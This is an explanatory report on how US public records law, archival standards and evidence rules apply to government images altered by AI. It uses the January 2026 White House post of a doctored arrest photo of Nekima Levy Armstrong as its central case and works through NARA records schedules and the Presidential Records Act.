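# Archives, public records law and evidence rules when official images may be altered by AI

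## What goes wrong for the record when a government posts an altered photo?

Governments publish photographs and video of their own work, from arrests to military strikes, that historians and courts later use as evidence. In the 2020s officials also began to publish images altered or generated with artificial intelligence (AI), some of them hard to tell from real photographs or video. Public records laws, archival standards and court rules of evidence all apply to such images, but lawyers and archivists developed most of these rules for paper and film. The clearest example so far of the difficulty of applying them to AI images comes from the United States in January 2026.

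### The arrest photograph of January 22, 2026

On January 18, 2026, protesters interrupted a service at Cities Church in St. Paul, Minnesota, where an official of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) also serves as a pastor. Four days later federal agents arrested Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights attorney who had helped lead the protest. *White House shares altered image showing arrest of civil rights attorney* (2026), an Associated Press fact check in The Journal, gives the times of the posts that followed, all in Eastern time. Attorney General Pam Bondi announced the arrest on the social network X at 9:28 a.m. At 10:21 Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem posted a photograph of Levy Armstrong under escort, her expression neutral. At 10:54 the official White House account posted what looked like the same photograph, except that Levy Armstrong was sobbing, with tears on her cheeks.

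The White House version had a banner calling her a "far-left agitator" but no notice that the photo had been altered. It had roughly 2.5 million views by that afternoon, according to the Daily Herald's *White House shares doctored image portraying arrested church protester in tears*. Vice President JD Vance reposted it.

News organizations established the alteration mainly by comparing the two images. Thompson (2026), in *Fact Check* for the fact-checking site Lead Stories, laid one over the other and found the officer's body and the background identical. The Associated Press pointed to the badge on the person behind Levy Armstrong and the lights shining through a curtain, which are in the same position in each image. The most telling match is the pixelation on the arresting officer's face in Noem's version, which appears unchanged in the White House's. Pixelation is added after a photo is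 taken, so the White House picture must derive from the pixelated file and cannot be a second photo taken a moment later.

An overlay proves that two images share a source, but not which face is real. Levy Armstrong provided better evidence the next day by releasing a video her husband had shot. *Minnesota activist released after she catches White House manipulating images* (Brook and Raza, 2026) describes more than seven minutes of footage, from the agents' approach to her arrival at the government vehicle, in which she never appears to cry. Her lawyer, Jordan Kushner, who was there, also said she stayed calm. Image searches in The Intercept's *White House Doctored Photo With AI* (2026) are consistent with this. They traced the composed face to Noem's posts and the weeping one to the White House account, and found no earlier appearance of either.

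It is less certain that the editor used AI. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, *The New York Times* tested both images with a commercial detector, which rated Noem's image real and found signs of manipulation in the other. Reporters then got nearly identical results by asking the AI tools Gemini and Grok to alter Noem's photograph. The edit would have taken little effort with AI, though ordinary photo-editing software could also have produced it. Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at the University of California, Berkeley, told CBS News, in *White House posts an altered photo of Minnesota protester's arrest*, that AI was likely but the method was unclear. Google's watermark checker gave The Intercept contradictory answers.

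Lead Stories asked the White House press office whether it had altered the photograph, and why. Kaelan Dorr, the deputy communications director, answered by quoting his own post on X: "Enforcement of the law will continue. The memes will continue." Other outlets got the same reply. In *White House Admits to Sharing a Fake Photo of Minnesota Activist*, a spokesperson told NOTUS that the account "often posts memes" to get its message across, and that pictures of detainees President Trump had shown reporters that Monday "were not digitally altered." The White House was asking the public to treat some of its realistic images as jokes and others as documentation, though nothing on the images showed which were which. No one there denied the edit or said who made it, with what tool or from which file.

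### A genuine post and a false picture

The word "fake" is too coarse for anyone who has to keep or judge the weeping image. The image is an authentic government communication, because the White House posted it on its own account at the time shown, but it is also a false picture of the arrest. In archivists' terms, the post has *authenticity*, the quality of being what a record purports to be, made by the person and at the time it claims. It lacks *reliability*, the trustworthiness of a record as a statement of the facts it describes or shows.

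The distinction is much older than AI and belongs to diplomatics. In *Diplomatics*, the archival scholar Luciana Duranti describes the field as the study of how documents are created and passed down, and of how they relate to their creators and to the facts represented in them. Duranti also separates historical truth from juridical truth, and holds that they belong to different logical categories, that neither outranks the other, and that they need not conflict. For example, a medieval charter can be a genuine act of a king and still misreport the event it recites.

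In this report, a *record* is recorded information that a law requires a public body to manage and keep for a set time. Noem's post and the White House's may both qualify, though possibly under different statutes. An *original* is the earliest surviving capture of a scene, such as the camera file, before any edit that changes what it shows. An *altered version* is a copy in which someone has changed what the image shows, with AI or otherwise.

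Press reports called Noem's image the original. It was enough to show that the tears were false, but it had also been edited, since someone had already hidden the officer's face. The government presumably has the unblurred file, if it survives. Brook and Raza describe an agent who held up a phone during the arrest and told Levy Armstrong that the recording was "not going to be on Twitter," and News From The States' *Federal agents arrested the wrong Black woman* (2026) also reports that agents filmed themselves making the arrest. It is not known whether the photograph came from that phone or from another camera.

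That is a gap in *provenance*, the documented history of who made, held and changed an item. The public history of the weeping image starts with Noem's post and ends with the White House's, and it doesn't cover the 33 minutes in between.

Levy Armstrong's defense soon relied on this distinction. In early February, Kushner asked the court to lift the conditions on her release and listed the altered photograph among the signs of what the motion called the government's "nakedly obvious bad faith," a phrase quoted in The New Republic's *White House's AI-Edited Arrest Photo Comes Back to Bite Them in Court*. The argument needs the image to be both authentic and unreliable, because it is evidence of government bad faith only if the White House posted it and the tears were fake. Defense lawyers disagree about how much such an image would help a defendant. Jeffrey Lichtman told The Intercept that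 he would try to use it as evidence of a political prosecution, while Ron Kuby expected no dismissal and no meaningful sanction from a judge. Burris (2026), in *Prosecution of church protesters hits snag over anti-Christian allegations*, reports a further defense filing on November 10.

An office that deleted the weeping image as a fake would destroy evidence of what the White House told the public about a defendant, but keeping only that image would give later readers a false account of the arrest under a genuine government label. To avoid both errors, the office needs both images and a note of how they relate. Without the copy Noem posted first, nobody could have shown which pixels had changed. EFF goes further and says the public might never have known what the arrest looked like without her post, which is slightly too strong given the husband's video.

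### Three bodies of rules

Records statutes require public bodies to document their business, keep the documents, and destroy them only under approved rules. In the United States the main ones are the Federal Records Act, for agencies, and the Presidential Records Act of 1978, for the president, the vice president and their staff. The National Archives and Records Administration (NARA) sets the rules for federal records and keeps the permanent ones. The statutes are meant to let citizens, Congress and later officials find out what the government did, so that it can be held accountable. They determine whether an item must be kept, which office must keep it, and for how long. An item's accuracy doesn't affect whether it is a record, so a misleading press release counts as one just as an accurate release does.

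Archival standards apply once someone has kept the item. Most are professional norms, such as the international records management standard ISO 15489 or the ethics code of the Society of American Archivists. They address authenticity, meaning whether the item in custody is what it purports to be and whether anyone has changed it since it arrived. An archivist can record a cryptographic hash of a file, a short string computed from its contents that changes if the file does, and check it again decades later. The hashes of the White House image would match even though it falsely shows Levy Armstrong weeping. Archival methods protect false pictures as well as true ones, and leave readers to judge reliability from the surrounding records.

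Evidence rules govern what a judge lets a jury see. Under the Federal Rules of Evidence, the party that offers an item must produce enough evidence to support a finding that the item is what that party claims it is, so the proof required depends on the claim. If Kushner offers the weeping image as a White House post, proof that the White House posted it is enough. A prosecutor who offered the same file to show Levy Armstrong's demeanor would need a witness or other proof that the image shows her actual expression. Of the three bodies of rules, only evidence rules regularly require someone to state what a picture is supposed to prove.

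### Kinds of alteration

Almost every published photograph has been edited in some way, and most editing does not harm the record. *Ordinary processing* covers cropping, resizing and corrections to exposure or color. The National Press Photographers Association provides a usable test in a statement reproduced in PetaPixel's *NPPA 'Emphatically Opposes' White House's Manipulation of Journalistic Images* (2026), which condemns edits that change the substance of a scene, distort its context or give a false impression. The test depends on an edit's effect rather than the technique used, so a crop that removes the person who threw the punch fails it. A change of tone can fail it too. EFF recalls the criticism of *Time* magazine in 1994 for a cover that darkened a photograph of O.J. Simpson, and according to both EFF and Kushner's motion, the White House image darkened Levy Armstrong's skin as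 well as adding tears.

*Declared illustration* includes cartoons, obvious fantasy and plainly labeled images. Two days before the arrest, Trump had posted an AI-generated picture of himself holding an American flag in Greenland. Such an image has no camera original to lose, and an archive can keep it as it would keep a political poster. Farid put one of Trump's AI videos in the same class. It shows the president dumping feces on protesters from a fighter jet, and Farid told the Daily Herald that it was tasteless but "not designed to be deceptive."

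The White House tried to put the arrest photograph in the same class by calling it a meme. David Rand, who studies misinformation at Cornell University, told Huamani (2026), in *The White House vows 'the memes will continue'*, that the word looked like an attempt to present the image as a joke, like the earlier cartoons, and so shield the White House from criticism. In the same article, Zach Henry, a Republican communications consultant, says that people who live online would recognize a meme instantly, while their grandparents might not. Henry means this as praise for the technique, but it supports Rand's point. If only part of today's audience understands the label, it will do little to help a historian in fifty years recognize that the photograph was altered.

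*AI enhancement* is harder to classify. Software that sharpens a blurred face or enlarges a small one adds statistically plausible detail that the camera may not have recorded. Someone may use it honestly, to get a clearer picture, and still produce a jawline or a license plate digit that was never there. Only the input file can show which details came from the scene.

The weeping image belongs to the class *realistic alteration of content*. The editor changes the one thing the viewer is looking at and keeps the real setting, officer and light, which make the change more believable. Don Moynihan, a professor of public policy at the University of Michigan, told the Daily Herald that this subtlety made the image a new level of manipulative propaganda compared with more obvious frauds.

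### The Women's March photograph

These problems can arise without AI or any intention to smear someone. In January 2020 *The Washington Post* reported that NARA itself had altered a photograph on show at its museum in Washington. *National Archives Apologizes for Alteration of 2017 Women's March Image* (Price, 2020) reproduces the opening of the story. A 49-by-69-inch display at the entrance to an exhibit on women's suffrage showed the 2017 Women's March from one angle and a 1913 suffrage march on the same avenue from another. Staff had blurred words on four of the 2017 protest signs, including Trump's name and references to female anatomy. NARA's spokeswoman first defended the blurring, telling the *Post* that the agency was nonpartisan and was keeping out of current politics.

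The defense lasted about a day before the National Archives (2020) took the display down and apologized on January 18. In its statement, the agency said that the photograph was a graphic licensed for promotion, not an archival record, but that it had still been "wrong to alter the image." Four days later, David Ferriero, then the Archivist of the United States, wrote in the National Archives' *Accepting Responsibility, Working to Rebuild Your Trust* (2020) that staff had thought the edit acceptable because the picture was commercial and hung outside the gallery. He now held that an archive must present materials without alteration "whether they are ours or not." The Society of American Archivists' *SAA Statement* (2020) was harsher and called the alteration "fraudulent and deceptive." It cited the society's ethics code, which forbids archivists to manipulate records to conceal facts and requires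 them to document any action that may change a record.

The display was easy to correct because an unaltered copy of the photograph existed outside the government's control. By January 22 the intact photograph hung beside the one from 1913. No one outside the government can restore the Levy Armstrong photograph without the camera file.

In a comment under Ferriero's post, a reader, Eric Johnson-DeBaufre, argued that NARA should keep the blurred display and the letters of protest because the display was now part of the institution's history. Another commenter replied that the Federal Records Act covers NARA's own files, like any other agency's, and that those of permanent value go into its holdings as Record Group 64. If that is right, the blurred display could be a federal record even though the original photograph never was.

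## Must a federal agency keep an altered image and its original?

A federal agency that publishes an altered image must keep it until a NARA-approved schedule allows its destruction. The agency must usually keep the original too, though it could make a reasonable argument for deleting it based on NARA's schedules. Congress and NARA wrote most of these rules without AI images in mind, so agencies have to apply general definitions to each file separately. There are often more than two files, since an AI edit can also leave a prompt, rejected outputs, a log of the tool's use and a social media post.

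### What the Federal Records Act covers

The Federal Records Act (FRA) requires agencies to create records as well as keep them. Under section 3101 of title 44 of the US Code, each agency must have "adequate and proper documentation" of its organization, functions, policies, decisions, procedures and essential transactions. The purposes of this documentation, listed in NARA's regulations in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), *Creation and Maintenance of Federal Records*, include allowing scrutiny by Congress and protecting the rights of people whom government action directly affects, which clearly includes anyone federal agents arrest.

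Section 3301 of the U.S. Code, *Definition of records*, covers recorded information in any form. Until 2014 it listed photographs alongside books, papers and maps. Congress then replaced the list with a broader phrase that includes all traditional kinds of record and any information "created, manipulated, communicated, or stored" digitally. "Manipulated" here probably means processed, as in computing, rather than doctored. Either way, a digital photograph is recorded information both before and after an edit that changes what it shows.

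A federal agency must also have made or received the item, under federal law or in the course of public business. Under NARA's regulations, "made" covers whatever agency staff create and record in their official duties, by any method and in any medium. "Received" covers material that staff accept from anyone, including private citizens. An agent's phone photo of an arrest therefore meets this part of the definition, as does a bystander's picture that a press office accepts. Marking the file "personal" makes no difference if staff use it for public business.

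The agency must also have preserved the item, or the item must be "appropriate for preservation." Without that second phrase, an office could avoid the Act by never filing anything. But the regulations define that phrase as material that should be kept "in the judgment of the agency," which gives officials more discretion than any other part of the definition does.

The last element is the reason for keeping the item, which must be its value as evidence of what the government did or the value of the information in it. An altered arrest photograph is a poor source of information about the arrest but good evidence of the agency's conduct. The unaltered photograph has both kinds of value.

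The Act excludes two kinds of material that matter for images. The first is library and museum material that an agency keeps solely for reference or exhibition. This exclusion weakens the argument of the commenter who thought the Act might require NARA to keep its blurred Women's March display. But NARA's regulations describe the excluded exhibits as objects "lacking evidential value," and the display arguably gained evidential value once the public objected to it.

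The other exclusion covers duplicates that an agency keeps only for convenience. An altered version is not a duplicate because it shows something different, and even an exact copy can be a record if staff use it for a separate purpose. NARA's *Guide to Inventorying, Scheduling, and Disposition of Federal Records* (2025) treats copies that an agency posts on a website as records for this reason, so a press office could not justify deleting a posted image by calling it a copy.

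If agency staff cannot tell whether something is a record, the regulations require them to treat it as one. The Archivist of the United States can also decide whether it is a record, and that decision binds every federal agency.

### Posts on social media

A post on an agency's official account will nearly always meet this definition. NARA's *Guidance on managing social media records* (2013), also known as Bulletin 2014-02, lists four questions, and a "yes" to any of them makes the content likely to be a federal record. Does the content contain evidence of the agency's policies, business or mission? Is the information available only on the social media site? Does the agency use the tool to convey official information? Is there a business need for the information? For a cabinet secretary's announcement of an arrest, like Noem's on January 22, the answer to at least two would be "yes". If the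 post included an altered picture that appears nowhere else, the answer to a third would also be "yes".

To preserve a post, an agency must save more than the picture, because NARA requires a complete record to have content, context, structure and metadata such as the author and date. In the Levy Armstrong case, the posting times showed which version of the image came first.

The bulletin also requires an agency to treat a social media record as permanent until a schedule covers it. An agency may leave short-lived records on the platform, but it should export long-term and permanent ones to its own recordkeeping system, since the platform could close or its operator could delete content. The agency would keep its duties in either case. Brewer (2022), writing as the government's chief records officer in *Reminder of Records Management Guidance Governing Agency Use of Social Media*, said that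 agencies cannot delete records from a platform without an approved schedule. An agency that takes down an altered picture after complaints must still have a copy of the post.

### NARA's AI memorandum of August 2026

The memorandum that deals directly with AI is NARA's *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*. Fischer (2026), the acting chief records officer, sent it to agency records officers on August 21, 2026, with a covering memorandum of the same title. The guidance affects many people. FedScoop's *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says* cites an official's figure of more than 3.4 million AI users across the government in May.

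NARA's starting point is that using an AI platform does not by itself create a federal record. Whether a prompt, output or log becomes one depends on what the agency does with it. NARA gives six circumstances to consider:

- staff used the material in official business;
- they relied on it in making a decision;
- they circulated it to others;
- the agency integrated it into its systems;
- the agency had control of it;
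- the agency must keep it for business or legal reasons.

The six items are better understood as factors to weigh than as requirements that must all be met. Although the list joins them with "and," NARA introduces them as examples of relevant circumstances, and the summary at the start of its memorandum joins them with "or."

NARA then sorts common AI materials into likely records and likely non-records. Most of the pairs below differ only in what someone did with the material.

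| Material | Likely a record | Likely not a record |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Saved in an agency system, and circulated or used for an official purpose | Never captured, circulated or used in the work |
| Outputs | Saved in an agency system and used for official business | Results on which the agency never acts |
| Meeting notes | Circulated, or serving as the official record of the meeting | Made to jog the user's memory and not circulated |
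| Audit trails (logs of queries and results) | Captured and used for official business, such as an investigation | Kept for the user's convenience, or never acted on |
| Software | Algorithms, models or code written by or for the agency | Commercial products, such as Gemini or ChatGPT, without significant agency changes |
| Data | Copies of agency records used to train AI | Data the government does not own, such as a purchased set it must return |
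| Administration | Papers on buying and running AI platforms | |

Two worked examples show how an AI log's status as a record can depend on its use. In one, an employee asks an AI platform questions for a white paper and keeps the log in case it proves useful, but then changes topic and never uses or shares the answers. NARA considers this material likely non-record. In the other, a security office suspects an employee of misusing resources, extracts that person's AI log and uses it to investigate. The log then becomes a record, and the agency must file it with the investigation.

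An agency decides how long to keep an AI product based on what kind of record it is. NARA writes that "the fact that AI was used is secondary." An email that AI wrote follows the schedule for emails, and a report follows the schedule for reports.

This is sensible for text. Someone who sends an AI-drafted email adopts its words, and the recipient can hold the sender to them. But people trust a photograph because a camera recorded the scene, so the use of AI to change its contents is among the most important facts about it. The memorandum does not address this difference or mention images at all. The five common uses of AI that NARA lists all involve text: answering research questions, summarizing documents, drafting, transcribing or summarizing meetings, and revising documents.

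The general rules apply to images, since a photograph altered by AI is an output and an agency that saves and publishes it uses it for official business. An agency following the memorandum would file the altered photograph as it files its other photographs. The memorandum would not require the agency to note that AI had changed the picture or to keep the file that went into the tool. By contrast, some states require certain offices to keep AI drafts.

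### Schedules and retention periods

Most federal records are temporary. An agency may destroy them when their retention period ends, but only under a records schedule that NARA has approved. The General Records Schedules (GRS) cover types of records common to many agencies, and each agency writes its own schedules for the rest. Under the eCFR's *Unlawful or Accidental Removal, Defacing, Alteration, or Destruction of Records*, it is unlawful destruction to dispose of an unscheduled record, or of a temporary record before its retention period ends.

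NARA's *General Records Schedule 5.2* (2023) sets the shortest retention periods. The Department of Energy's copy, *General Records Schedule (GRS) 5.2* (2022), updated in August 2026, still follows that edition. Item 010 covers *transitory records*, which an agency needs only briefly, generally for less than 180 days, and can destroy when it no longer needs them. Item 020 covers *intermediary records*, which must "exist for the sole purpose of creating a subsequent record." An agency may destroy these when it creates or updates the final record or when its business need ends, "whichever is later."

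Both items also require that the agency not need the record for its legal or financial duties, or to make, support, review or document a decision.

The AI memorandum summarizes these items too loosely. It describes an intermediary record as one "used in the creation of a subsequent record" and lets agencies destroy it as soon as the later record exists. It omits the word "sole", the condition about decision-making and the requirement to wait until business use ends. Nearly any source file meets this looser description. The schedule, not the memorandum, authorizes destruction, so an agency that relied on the summary alone could delete files it had no authority to delete.

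The schedule closest to published images is NARA's *General Records Schedule 6.4* (2017), on public affairs. Three of its items matter here:

- Item 020 lets an agency destroy a social media post after 90 days if the post's information was released or captured elsewhere and the agency has also captured the post.
- Item 030 covers production files, such as drafts, working copies and preliminary artwork, which an agency may destroy when it no longer needs them.
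- Item 050 covers routine photographs and recordings of award ceremonies, social events and other activities unrelated to the agency's mission, with a period of two years.

GRS 6.4 excludes the material most likely to cause disputes. Each agency needs its own schedule for final products, including mission-related audiovisual materials. NARA's *Frequently Asked Questions about GRS 6.4, Public Affairs Records* (2024) explains that the value of these records varies between agencies and that many are permanent.

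Agencies' rules differ. NARA's *Request for Disposition Authority* (2021), which covers its own public affairs records, classifies original content on its public website and social media as permanent records and copies as temporary. The Pentagon's records schedule, in Washington Headquarters Services' *700 Series OATSD Public Affairs*, lists final products and original source materials under separate file numbers.

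The Department of Homeland Security has two department-wide schedules that could cover Noem's photograph. One, in NARA's *Request for Disposition Authority* (2014), is for public affairs and groups the Secretary with other officials at "Executive Level." The other, in NARA's *Request for Records Disposition Authority*, is for social media and information-sharing websites. Anyone checking how long the department must keep the photograph would start with these schedules and turn to GRS 6.4 only for what they leave out.

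### One photograph and the files around it

Suppose a photographer for a law enforcement agency takes a picture of an arrest and saves the camera file to a shared drive. A public affairs officer uploads a copy to a commercial AI tool and types a prompt asking for a more frightened expression. The tool produces four versions and logs the session. The officer rejects three versions and emails the fourth to a supervisor. The supervisor approves it, and the office posts it without a label. The agency has no schedule of its own for any of this material, so it can destroy the material only if the general schedules authorize it.

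| Item | Is it a record? | How long must the agency keep it? |
|---|---|---|
| Camera file | Yes | As if permanent until scheduled, unless GRS 5.2 item 020 applies |
| Prompt | Probably not, if it stays in the tool; yes, if the officer saves it in an agency system and uses it officially | No set period for a non-record; for a record, until business need ends (GRS 6.4 item 030) |
| Rejected outputs | Probably not, because nobody acted on them | No set period; until business need ends if they become records (GRS 6.4 item 030) |
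| Tool's audit log | Not until the agency captures it and uses it | No set period; if it joins an investigative file, as long as that file |
| Final image | Yes | As if permanent until scheduled |
| Post | Yes | 90 days if GRS 6.4 item 020 applies; otherwise as if permanent until scheduled |

The camera file and the final image most clearly qualify as records. Staff made both on duty, and both document the agency's work. Neither fits the two-year item for routine photographs, because arrests are part of a law enforcement agency's mission. GRS 6.4 also excludes the final image from the production files in item 030 because it is a final product.

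It is harder to say whether the prompt is a record. An employee wrote it on duty, and it is the clearest statement anyone will have of what the office wanted changed. NARA advises that information created by AI and passively retained by a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic is not necessarily "received" by the agency, but that doesn't settle the question for a prompt, which the agency's own employee made. However, NARA counts prompts as likely records only when they are saved in an agency system and then circulated or used officially, and it doesn't explain whether a licensed commercial tool is an agency system. On the facts here, the officer could probably clear the chat history without breaking a rule.

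The case for keeping the prompt and the rejected versions would be stronger if staff had circulated them. Under the regulations, an agency must keep working files as records if staff circulated them for purposes such as approval or comment and they contain unique information that helps explain an agency decision. If the officer had sent all four faces to the supervisor with the prompt and asked which to use, that email would probably qualify. The retention period could still be short. GRS 6.4 item 030 exempts working papers from routine destruction if they evaluate options for high-level policies and decisions, but choosing a face for a post would rarely count as one.

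The audit log would be the most useful item in a dispute, but it has the weakest protection. It could show who made the edit, with what tool and from which file, none of which the White House disclosed about the weeping image. Under NARA's approach to federal agencies, a log becomes a record when the agency captures and uses it, for instance in an investigation. An agency that prefers not to investigate itself need not capture or use the log. A records officer could argue that the log is "appropriate for preservation" because it bears on the rights of the person in the picture, but NARA's examples give that argument little support.

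Of the three certain records, the post could be kept for the shortest time. If the office files the final image in its own system and also captures the post, it can argue that the information was captured elsewhere and that it needs to keep the post for only 90 days. For a post of January 22, 2026, that period would have ended on April 22, but Levy Armstrong's lawyers were still filing in November. After 90 days, the agency might still have the image but not the caption, account name and time, which show how it presented the image to the public.

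That argument has two limits. GRS 6.4 covers high-level officials' communications with the public only if one of its items describes them, and the agency must schedule the rest itself. An agency also cannot lawfully destroy a record that is subject to a litigation hold or a Freedom of Information Act request, even if the schedule would otherwise allow it.

The analysis would change little if a contractor took or edited the photograph. Data that a contractor creates for the government's use are federal records if they are delivered to the government or fall under its legal control. Contracts for such data must also specify delivery of background material that may have reuse value. A contract that required only the finished picture and left the source files with the contractor would be badly drafted.

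### Could the agency delete the camera file?

The argument for deleting the camera file is that it existed only to create the posted image. The office assigned the photographer to take a picture for its account, and nobody used the file for anything else. Item 020 excludes only source records that an agency has digitized, such as scanned paper, so it does not exclude a camera file, which was digital from the start.

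The office could also cite NARA's *Frequently Asked Questions about GRS 5.2, Transitory and Intermediary Records* (2023). Its examples of intermediary records include word processing documents that have gone into a separate final document and recordings made expressly to produce meeting minutes. An officer could argue that a camera file serves the same purpose for a posted picture as a recording does for the minutes. If that argument failed, the officer could call the file a working copy under GRS 6.4 item 030 and destroy it when the office no longer needed it.

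The argument for keeping the file is stronger. In nearly all of the same examples, the substance of the earlier item survives in the later one. A paper form counts as intermediary only if all its significant information has gone into the electronic system. Drafts count only if they contain no significant changes or annotations and the agency doesn't need them to document its business. NARA expressly excludes early versions from item 020 if they contain information that the final record lacks, such as comments that show how staff made a decision.

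A realistic alteration removes information by design. If an agency altered a person's expression in a photo and then destroyed the camera file, it would have only the invented expression, so the camera file cannot be just a step toward the final record.

The conditions in item 020 also count against deleting the original. It is evidence of decision-making, since only a comparison of the two pictures can show exactly what the office decided to change. A prosecution, a complaint or a civil claim may create a legal obligation to keep it. It is also hard to argue that a photograph of an arrest was taken solely to feed a social media account, because it documents the agency's work whether or not anyone posts it. The introduction to GRS 5.2 describes the records it covers as ones that "do not document significant decisions or actions" of an agency, and an arrest is a significant action.

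Under NARA's note on recordings, an agency may destroy the recording of a meeting once it has a full transcript, but "meetings" do not include interrogations, interviews or other occasions for questioning someone. NARA evidently did not want agencies to destroy a recording when the subject might later dispute the government's account. An arrest is much closer to an interrogation than to a staff meeting, so the note is a useful comparison for images of arrests.

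Treating the camera file as a working copy under GRS 6.4 is a better basis for deleting it, but there is a similar obstacle. Item 030 excludes "unique collections of records or original materials" that an agency assembles to develop a product, and a camera file is original material in the ordinary sense. The office could answer that NARA's examples are interviews and oral histories, and that taking a single photograph is not assembling a collection. That answer has some merit, and the exclusion would apply more clearly to a photographer's whole set of frames from the arrest.

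The answer should therefore depend on how much the edit changed. If the office only cropped the picture and corrected its exposure, the posted version keeps most of what mattered, and the intermediary argument is plausible. If the office replaced the subject's expression, the argument fails under the text of item 020 and nearly every example NARA gives. Neither the schedule nor its questions and answers mention photographs, so this conclusion rests on analogy. NARA could settle the point by adding an example about edited photographs.

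NARA's audiovisual rules support keeping the camera file but don't quite require it. The eCFR's *What are special considerations in the maintenance of audiovisual records?* requires an agency that prepares different versions of an audiovisual production to keep an unaltered copy of each. Its examples are short, long and foreign-language versions, so the rule fits an edited video better than a single still picture.

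NARA was more explicit about film. Section 1237.12 of its regulations, as reproduced by FindLaw (2025), requires the original negative for permanent photographs on film, or the original transparency or slide if the picture was taken on one. For permanent motion pictures, it also covers outtakes and unedited footage of unrehearsed events, if they are of historical interest and properly described.

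Section 1237.28, which covers digital photographs, has no such requirement for the first capture. The version on FindLaw (2025) requires agencies to designate a record set of images and keep it separate from other versions. For permanent or unscheduled images, agencies must also record the photographer's identity, the camera's make and model, and any EXIF data (technical details that a camera embeds in its files). NARA's *Federal Records Management* (2024) changed only that section's paragraph on scanning.

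An agency could hardly meet these requirements with the edited file alone, especially if the AI tool had discarded the camera's data. It would be harder still for permanent or unscheduled digital images, because the regulation, as reprinted on CustomsMobile, calls for a master version at least comparable in quality to a 35 mm film photograph. The camera file is the natural candidate for that master. Agencies may choose any suitable format for temporary images.

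NARA's *Digital Photographic Records* (2003), since superseded, dates from when NARA first accepted digital photographs. It applied to pictures of "natural, real-world scenes or subjects" and excluded low-resolution copies made for agency websites and files that had lost quality through repeated editing and saving. NARA wanted something close to the first capture, and it evidently assumed that the picture would show what had been in front of the camera.

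### Altered copies and altered records

"Altering a record" has a narrower meaning in records law than in conversation. NARA's rule on unlawful destruction, in the eCFR, defines alteration as the *unauthorized* annotation of, addition to or deletion from a record. The definition doesn't depend on whether the change would deceive anyone.

An officer who copies the camera file, edits the copy to make the person in it look frightened, and posts it has therefore not altered a record in this sense. The officer has made a new record and left the camera file unchanged. The posted picture may mislead millions of people and violate other rules, but the record-alteration rule applies only to existing records.

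The same edit becomes unlawful if the officer saves the new face over the camera file. A supervisor's approval would be a weak defense. An agency can authorize staff to add a caption to a file, but saving a new picture over the old one destroys the old one, and a supervisor cannot authorize that before the retention period ends. The audiovisual rules are stricter, since they require agencies to protect such records from "accidental or deliberate alteration or erasure" and do not mention authorization. Agency heads must report unlawful alterations to NARA, and the penalties include fines and imprisonment, though enforcement is not guaranteed.

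AI enhancement makes it easy to destroy an original image in good faith. An investigator who uses AI software to sharpen a photo of a blurred license plate and saves the result under the same file name replaces what the camera recorded with the software's estimate. Saving the result under a new name would preserve both records.

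## Which rules cover images posted by the White House?

Images that White House staff make or post fall under the Presidential Records Act (PRA), not the Federal Records Act (FRA). The PRA probably covers AI prompts and rejected outputs that an agency could discard under the FRA. But the PRA leaves a sitting president in control of the records, and the public must usually wait years to see them. Since April 2026 the Justice Department has maintained that the whole PRA is unconstitutional. A federal judge disagreed in May and ordered White House staff to comply, and the government appealed.

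### Two statutes for one photograph

The Federal Records Act applies to Noem's copy of the Levy Armstrong photograph because it came from a department. The White House posted its version 33 minutes later, and that version falls under section 2201(2) of title 44. The section covers material created or received by the president, the president's immediate staff, or a unit of the Executive Office of the President that advises or assists the president, in activities related to the president's duties. It excludes the "official records of an agency."

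An image can therefore leave records in both systems. If the department emailed the photograph to the White House, the department's copy remained an agency record and the White House's copy became a presidential record. If White House staff instead downloaded it from Noem's post, their copy is still a presidential record because they received it for official purposes. The PRA also covers Vice President Vance's repost if it related to his official duties, because section 2207 treats vice-presidential records the same way as presidential ones.

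| | Noem's copy | The White House's copy |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | FRA | PRA |
| Who controls destruction | NARA, by approving schedules | The president, after getting the Archivist's written views |
| When the public can request it | Now, under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) | Generally five years after the president leaves office |

The Federal Records Act (FRA) cannot serve as a fallback for the White House copy because it has never applied to presidential records, as the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Authority to Regulate Presidential Recordkeeping* (2026) explains.

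### What the Presidential Records Act requires

Presidents owned their papers until the 1970s. After Richard Nixon resigned in 1974, he reached an agreement with the head of the General Services Administration that would have allowed him to have the White House tapes destroyed. Congress overrode the agreement with a law that put Nixon's records under government control, and in 1978 passed the Presidential Records Act (PRA) for later presidents.

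The Presidential Records Act (PRA) gives the United States ownership of presidential records from the start. Judge John Bates of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia explained how the rest of the Act works in *American Historical Association v. Trump* (2026). It covers "documentary materials," which include electronic records, so a digital photograph qualifies. The president must take the steps needed to document official activities and decisions adequately, and must preserve the resulting records.

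Personal records, such as diaries, are exempt. These are materials "of a purely private or nonpublic character" that have no connection to official duties. Bates also lists campaign information as personal, but material about the president's political activities still counts as a presidential record if it relates to official duties.

A sitting president who wants to destroy records must go through several steps:

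1. The president determines that the records no longer have administrative, historical, informational or evidentiary value.
2. The president obtains the written views of the Archivist of the United States.
3. If the Archivist thinks that Congress may have a special interest in the records, or that consulting it would serve the public interest, the Archivist asks congressional committees for advice.
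4. In that case the president must send the committees a disposal schedule and wait at least 60 days while Congress is in session.

After the waiting period, the president may destroy the records. In *Armstrong v. Bush* (1991), a case unrelated to Levy Armstrong, the D.C. Circuit appeals court held that neither the Archivist nor Congress can veto the decision. The wait gives Congress time to object, issue a subpoena or pass a law.

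The Archivist takes custody of presidential records when the president leaves office. The public can generally request them under FOIA five years later. The departing president can restrict some categories, including national defense material and confidential advice, for up to twelve years. Trump's term ends in January 2029, so the public could generally request its records from January 2034, and some could stay closed until 2041. Former and sitting presidents may also claim privilege before any release. Courts, congressional committees and a later president can get access earlier under certain conditions.

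### The edited image, its source file and its prompt

The published version of an altered White House image is easier to classify than the other files behind it. Staff created it and posted it on an official account to announce an arrest, so it is neither private nor nonpublic. Calling it a meme doesn't change that. A picture that a campaign made and posted on its own account would be harder to classify.

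The source file is also a presidential record if White House staff received it for their work. An agency might try to delete such a file under the schedule for intermediary records, but that schedule covers only agency records. To delete it, the White House would have to follow the PRA's disposal procedure and determine that the file had no remaining evidentiary value, which would be hard to justify for the only file that shows what the editor changed. Keeping the source file might not preserve the original image. In the Levy Armstrong case, it would save only the pixelated copy. When a White House photographer takes the picture, the camera file itself falls under the PRA.

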